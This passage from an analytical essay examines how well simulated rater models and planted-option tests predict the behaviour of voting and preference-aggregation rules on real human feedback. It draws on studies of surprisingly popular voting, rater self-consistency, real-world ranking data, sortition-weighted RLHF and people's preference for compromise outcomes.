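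2. From these distances, estimate the share of experts and how widely each group's votes and predictions were scattered. The estimated share of experts was below 20%.
3. Generate artificial raters from a mixture of the same kind, and estimate the same quantities for them.
4. Compare the two sets of estimates, and compare how well Copeland and Partial-SP worked on the real and artificial data.

The estimates and the trends in accuracy were similar. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the mixture accurately models how people voted. However, the comparison shows only that the model can imitate data its designers had already seen. It did not test forecasts for new people or new questions.

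The expert group was also partly assumed. Before using the distances, the fitting procedure assumed that the dispersion of experts' votes followed a distribution centered at about 0.15. The program that generated the artificial raters drew the experts' dispersion from the same distribution, so some of the similarity between real and artificial experts could come from this shared assumption.

A deeper problem is that the model doesn't naturally allow for shared misconceptions. As with a single Mallows group, ordinary rules also succeed with enough raters. But the method is meant for questions such as the one about Philadelphia, where the majority is wrong. When participants ranked four paintings and predicted a full ranking, votes alone had an average correlation of −0.10 with the true prices, which suggests that some errors were shared.

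In *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), the same researchers, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, fitted the data from the 432 participants again and found that adding a third, intermediate group to the two-group model improved the fit significantly, while further groups added little. Surprisingly popular voting then did better than Copeland with both simulated and real raters. The simulation correctly indicated which method would do better with real raters, but it compared only two methods, one of which had the advantage of extra information, and it assumed that just 1% of raters were experts.

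*SP-Rank* also includes a numerical check. Hosseini and colleagues fitted each model to the real data, used the fitted model to generate artificial answers, and then refitted it to those answers. The table shows how far the second estimates were from the first.

| Estimate | Mallows, two groups | Mallows, three groups | Plackett-Luce, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts | 2% | 37% | 69% |
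| Experts' votes | 3% | 80% | 18% |
| Experts' predictions | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Non-experts' votes | 37% | 36% | 31% |
| Non-experts' predictions | 49% | 51% | 154% |

This procedure tests whether the fitting method can recover numbers that the researchers put into a simulation. A model could pass perfectly and still describe people badly. The large errors show that the estimates for non-experts, who make up most of the raters, are unreliable even when the model is true. The three-group Mallows model fits people better, but the numbers for its experts are much harder to estimate, which makes it difficult to choose between models.

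Of these experiments, only the one by Mao and colleagues checks whether simulations predict the performance ranking of several ordinary rules on human data. The simulations did not predict the ranking for finding the best option. Other groups have tested surprisingly popular voting on forecasts. For example, Michael Lee and colleagues applied it to American football games in 2018. But picking the winner of a game is a choice between two answers, so it can't show how Borda, plurality and Kemeny compare.

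Mao and colleagues' data would allow a stricter test of a noise model. A researcher could fit the model to half the puzzles, use it to predict each rule's recovery rate on the other half, and compare the predictions with the results. A model that allowed for differences in effort might pass where the standard ones failed.

### Errors about facts and differences over values

Some of these findings about people probably apply to AI training. People paid to compare chatbot answers probably also differ in how carefully they read, and some of what they judge is factual, such as whether an answer contains an arithmetic mistake. A rule that works badly with careless raters in the puzzle task may also work badly with them in AI training.

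The experiments provide much less information about disagreement over values, where raters' differences are not errors. Even the questions about paintings concerned only which one had sold for more, and people who agree on prices may still prefer different paintings. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each question has a single true answer and set aside cases where the answer is contested.

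The assumption matters because *SP-Rank* has also been suggested for training reward models. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a gentle answer and 40% a blunt one, but raters predict on average that only 25% will choose the blunt one. Surprisingly popular voting then selects the blunt answer because it got more votes than predicted. If the question were factual, the extra votes might come from people who know something the majority doesn't. Here they may only mean that raters underestimated how many people like blunt answers, which is no reason to overrule the majority.

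## How real disagreement differs from artificial profiles

A count of votes can't show whether raters made mistakes or want different things. Suppose 70% of a large population choose answer A over answer B. This could be because A is better and everyone picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, or because nobody makes mistakes and 30% of people firmly prefer B. A designer who plants A as the correct option is correcting errors in the first case but overruling a minority in the second.

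| What a tester would observe | Everyone errs 30% of the time | 30% firmly prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 70% | 70% |
| Two different raters agree | 58% | 58% |
| A rater agrees with their own earlier choice | 58% | 100% |

Pooled comparisons from many people reveal only the first two rows, which are identical. The third row requires the same people to judge the same pair twice. If q is a rater's own probability of choosing A, then

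same-rater agreement − different-rater agreement = 2 × variance of q across raters

In the first case q is 0.7 for everyone, so the difference is 0. In the second case q is 1 for some raters and 0 for the rest, and the difference is 0.42. The formula assumes that raters make a fresh judgment the second time. If they repeat their first answer from memory, their views will look firmer than they are.

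### How often people agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in widely used feedback datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about their users, includes a retest. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The calculated standard error is about 5 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because only ten people took part. Raters could also call two answers about the same, so some of the mismatches may come from people who no longer saw a difference.

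As a rough guide, if each comparison is a choice between two answers and all raters are equally reliable, agreement of 68% means that a judgment departs from the rater's own firm view 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that error rate, a reported 70/30 split would come from a population in which 83% prefer A and 17% prefer B. More than half of the votes for B would be errors by people who prefer A.

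People repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but this 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked instead for cases in which one person had rated two similar items. In PluriHarms, one of their datasets, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. In 281 comparisons, the same rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Differences in wording may explain some of these gaps, but a gap of 100 points is hard to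 explain that way.

Ghafouri and colleagues also use PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds talk to language models and score the answers, with a record of who gave each score. They found a difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 on average to produce that overall average. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical text differed by only 35 on average. These PRISM figures need checking before a designer uses them to set a noise level.

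The 44 cases can't provide a retest rate either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, but they illustrate what noise can look like. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and probably had no real opinion of it. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models treat every report as a weak signal of a correct order. The second person's scores may be such a signal, but the first person's probably carry no information.

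Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences by secretly swapping their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps and often justified the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it doesn't measure how often people would choose differently if asked again, since they may have trusted the page or forgotten the text.

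Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, only 56% of the time. This figure and the 68% retest rate come from different tasks and different people, so the true mix of noise and stable disagreement is unknown. If both had come from the same pairs, the formula above would give a variance of 0.06, which would mean a lot of noise and some stable disagreement. A study that measured both rates on the same pairs could estimate the mix.

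### Why raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in the feedback dataset MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. These rates don't show whether the disagreement is stable. If one answer were better in every pair and three raters each erred independently 20% of the time, they would split on 48% of pairs.

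Giving the second judgment to a different person doesn't help separate inconsistency from disagreement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a consistency check in which one person compared two answers and another compared them in reverse order, so that neither could rely on memory. The researchers took the high rate of inconsistency as evidence that even qualified evaluators struggle to keep their preferences consistent. But two people with firm, opposite views would produce the same result.

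Some apparent disagreement also comes from forcing people to choose. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and could call a pair equal. The two groups gave the same judgment 70% of the time and opposite judgments only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If everyone who saw no difference had picked an answer at random, opposite judgments would have risen to at least 17%. The artificial profiles described so far mostly use strict rankings, which can't distinguish indifference from opposition.

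Stable disagreement has several causes, which require different planted options. If a user asks about "Mercury" without saying whether they mean the planet or the metal, each reading has its own best answer, and the right response may be to ask which one they mean. Raters who disagree about how long or formal an answer should be differ in taste, while those who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may differ in values. Wu cites research that attributes diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples to systematic factors rather than random noise.

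Raters may also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time, so their disagreement would look stable in a retest, but it would disappear if the instructions specified which meaning to use. Repeated judgments can therefore separate noise from stable disagreement, but they can't show whether stable disagreement is about values.

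### Majority winners are common in real rankings

Many simulations use profiles in which majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the rules differ most on these profiles. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, give an idea of how often such cycles occur outside simulations. They collected 7,582 sets of rankings from 25 datasets. For each of the twelve datasets in their main analysis, they drew 500 smaller profiles, each with 30 rankings of 15 options.

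Of these profiles, 86% had a majority winner. Another 8% had an option that tied at least one contest but lost none, and in the remaining 6% every option lost at least one contest. A large group ranking 15 options at random would have a majority winner only about 39% of the time. Tests based on impartial culture with many options therefore have a much larger share of profiles without a majority winner than these data do.

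This difference affects how large one rule's lead over another appears. Suppose one rule's recovery rate for planted answers is 30 percentage points higher than another's in profiles without a majority winner, and the same in the rest. Its overall lead would be about 18 points with random rankings, but only 4 points with the mix that Boehmer and Schaar found. A test using only profiles without a majority winner would show the full 30-point lead.

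The rules also selected the majority winner more often than they did in most of Merrill's simulations. Copeland always selects it, and the table shows how often four other rules did.

| Rule | All twelve datasets | Lowest rate in any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 94% | 60% (city rankings) |
| Runoff | 93% | 59% (city rankings) |
| Plurality | 88% | 46% (city rankings) |
| Borda | 88% | 77% (Formula 1) |

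As a result, the rules often picked the same winner. Even Borda and plurality, the pair that agreed least, did so in 74% of profiles. In profiles without a majority winner, agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair of rules except Hare and runoff. The rules agreed much less on the whole ranking than on the winner.

However, most of these "elections" don't record anyone's opinion. A ranking may be the results of a Tour de France stage, a day's Spotify chart or a list of cities by pollution. In five of the datasets, the rankings were close to unanimous and about 96% of profiles had a majority winner. Several of those five consist of weekly rankings that build on the previous week's, which explains some of the agreement. Without the five, the overall share of profiles with a majority winner falls to about 79%. It was only 37% in the city rankings, where indicators such as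 healthcare and clean air rank the cities in conflicting orders.

The same data differ from what some common generators produce. Only 1.3% of the profiles were single-peaked, and nearly half would become single-peaked only if more than ten of their 15 options were removed. In the datasets closest to unanimity, rankings agreed more on the order of the top options than on the order of the bottom ones. A Mallows model can't reproduce this, because it treats the two ends of the ranking alike.

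It is hard to say whether AI feedback has as many majority winners. In PRISM, people score candidate answers within their own conversations, so few answers have scores from many people. In HelpSteer2, several people judge each pair, but majority preferences can't form a circle with only two options. Obviously bad answers would make a majority winner more likely, and several nearly identical good ones would make ties more likely. To find out, researchers would have to ask a large group to compare the same five or ten answers to each of many prompts.

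### Few comparisons and uneven participation

Simulated raters usually rank every option, while real ones judge only a few. The 87 people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supplied 821 usable judgments, or about nine each. A full ranking of ten answers to one prompt settles 45 comparisons, about five times as many. Tests that use full rankings are therefore likely to overstate how often a method would recover the correct option in AI training.

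Real raters also do unequal amounts of work. If ten people each make 100 comparisons and ninety people each make ten, the ten provide 53% of the data. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons mostly reflects those ten people. Sana, Wu and Wells, whose work is discussed below, avoid this by giving each rater the same total weight. Unequal workloads don't arise in a simulation with one ranking per rater.

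### Errors that raters share

Shared errors limit the recovery rate no matter how many raters there are, as in the earlier example of raters who consulted the same website. They are hard to measure in AI feedback because a shared mistake and a shared taste produce the same votes. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as the known number of dots in a picture, and there usually isn't one for feedback on advice or humour.

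Some indirect evidence suggests that noise in AI feedback is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation where errors are centred on the truth, removing the noisiest raters should improve the result, so these changes might look like corrections.

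But the rating scale could explain part of this pattern. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, whereas someone with more moderate views can. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove moderate opinions along with careless answers.

It matters which pairs are mislabelled, as well as how many. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. Most of the reward signal survived when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the widest score gaps, but almost none survived when they were on the pairs with the narrowest gaps. A shared habit, such as favouring the longer answer, could also most easily decide the vote on those narrow-gap pairs. A simulation that scatters the same number of errors at random would miss this damage.

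### Unrepresentative raters

In a typical planted-option test, the designer draws raters from the same population that defines the correct option. Developers instead recruit whoever is available and willing. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 70% of the first and 20% of the second prefer A to B. Across the population, 45% prefer A, so B should win a majority vote. But if three-quarters of the raters come from the first group, 57.5% of raters prefer A, and A wins. Adding more raters from the same source makes this wrong result more certain.

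In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) try to correct such imbalances with sortition, the random selection used to form citizens' assemblies. They ran a lottery among PRISM raters to select a panel matching the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. With a tolerance of 10% for each category, the largest possible panel had 145 members. One version of their method trains a language model only on the panel's preferences. Another uses all the raters but weights each by their chance of being selected.

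The researchers judged the trained models against 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had produced in a separate project. They ranked the models with six methods, including Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley-Terry. The model trained on the panel came first under all six, and the weighted version beat the one trained on the unweighted pool. Changing the raters therefore affected the outcome. The six methods compared trained models rather than raters' preferences, so their agreement on first place doesn't show that the choice of aggregation rule matters little during training.

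The panel is also less representative than its quotas suggest. It includes people from several countries who match American demographics, and the quotas apply to each characteristic separately. A panel can have the right number of older people and the right number of graduates but hardly any older graduates. Quotas and weights also can't correct for differences between people who volunteer to rate chatbots and otherwise similar people who don't. Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel, so part of that panel's advantage could be luck.

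### Strategic reports

Some raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences, whereas noise models assume that raters report what they believe, however imperfectly. Among the 21 raters in the first example, Borda chose B with 44 points to C's 38. Six of them had ranked the options C, B, D, A. If those six instead report C, D, A, B, B drops to 32 points and C, their favourite, wins. They could repeat the false ranking perfectly on a retest, so it would look like a firm preference.

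In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. One suitable rule picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Another takes a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which side each rater is on, so exaggerating has no effect. Under a standard reward model, raters can gain by misreporting because a vote on one pair of answers also changes the scores of other answers.

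Aggregation methods that resist manipulation can be worse at recovering the correct answer. For example, following one randomly chosen rater is only as accurate as a single rater, however large the group. A test with only honest raters would therefore favour the majority vote, and it would not include the manipulation that the random rule protects against.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry about misreporting but do not measure how often it happens. Paid raters may have little reason to steer a model, since they rarely know how their answers will affect it. Organised groups that send feedback on a public chatbot have more reason to try.

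### People often prefer a compromise

Most participants in an experiment by Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, would not have agreed with a designer who planted the majority winner as the fair result for raters who really want different things. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked 405 students in Zurich to choose for groups of five online workers. The students saw how each worker ranked three ways of sharing out tasks, but not what those ways were, so they couldn't favour the tasks they liked themselves. They knew that any of their choices might be carried out for a real group.

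The table shows three of the 17 main profiles, with the share of students who chose each option.

| The five workers' rankings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three C, B, A; two A, B, C | 0% | 61% | 38% |
| Four C, B, A; one A, B, C | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| Two C, B, A; two B, A, C; one A, B, C | 1% | 99% | 0% |

In the first profile, C is the majority winner and has the most first places and the highest Borda score. All six rules being compared would return C, but most students chose B, which every worker ranked second. A designer would record a recovery rate of 100% for all six rules if C were the planted option, and 0% if it were B.

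Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student to the rule that best fitted their choices. Fewer than 5% followed the majority rule, or 10.6% counting all rules that pick a majority winner when one exists. More than 60% fitted scoring rules that give second place more than half the value of first place. These rules favour compromises. B wins the first profile if second place is worth more than 0.6 of a first place, and the second profile if it is worth more than 0.8. The fit was good, and 42% of the students matched their assigned rule in every profile.

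Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results when deciding on donations to charities. *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, a later version of the paper by Ambuehl and Bernheim, concludes that most people care more about sparing others their worst outcome than about giving them their best.

The students also seem to have used the rankings to guess how strongly workers felt. Their choices were consistent when an option was unavailable but still appeared in the rankings. When the experimenters removed it from the rankings too, many choices changed. So the option people consider right can depend on the other options they see, even ones nobody would choose.

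The experiment has limits as a guide to AI training. The students knew the workers' true preferences, so they had no errors to correct. People who favour a compromise over tasks presumably don't want a compromise between a correct sum and an incorrect one. The groups were also tiny, and a rule's popularity doesn't prove that it is fair. Even so, the results undermine the idea that everyone would accept the majority winner as the correct option. No single rule had majority support among the students, so a designer can't simply plant the option that people in general would choose.

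### Failures that matter whatever the target

A defender of planted-option tests can reply that the tests don't need a universally accepted target to be useful, just as crash tests are useful even though most car journeys don't end in a crash. If a rule misses an option that is clearly right in an artificial profile, developers learn about a weakness they might not notice in real data, where nobody knows the right answer.

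The third profile in the table supports this reply. Nearly all the students chose B, which is the majority winner and has the highest Borda score. Plurality ties B with C because each has two first places, so it returns B only half the time. A test can also show that a rule changes its winner when the designer adds copies of a losing answer, or that a reward model can't represent the planted order. Developers would want to know about all three problems, whether they think fairness favors majorities or compromises.

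The reply is weaker when people disagree about the planted option. If a rule returns C in the first profile, only people who favour compromise would say it failed. The reply is also weaker when the failure requires unusual data. Circular majorities can reveal real differences between rules, but a developer needs to know how often they occur before giving up something else to avoid them. Noise can also mislead. Borda appeared to be the best way to find the top option with simulated raters, but it was one of the worst with human raters.

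A designer can address the first problem by checking whether people agree with the planted option. Before counting a miss against a rule, the designer can show the profile to a separate group and ask which option should win, as Ambuehl and Bernheim did. If 99% choose the planted option, the miss is good evidence against the rule, but if the group splits 61 to 38, it mainly shows which side of the disagreement the designer took.
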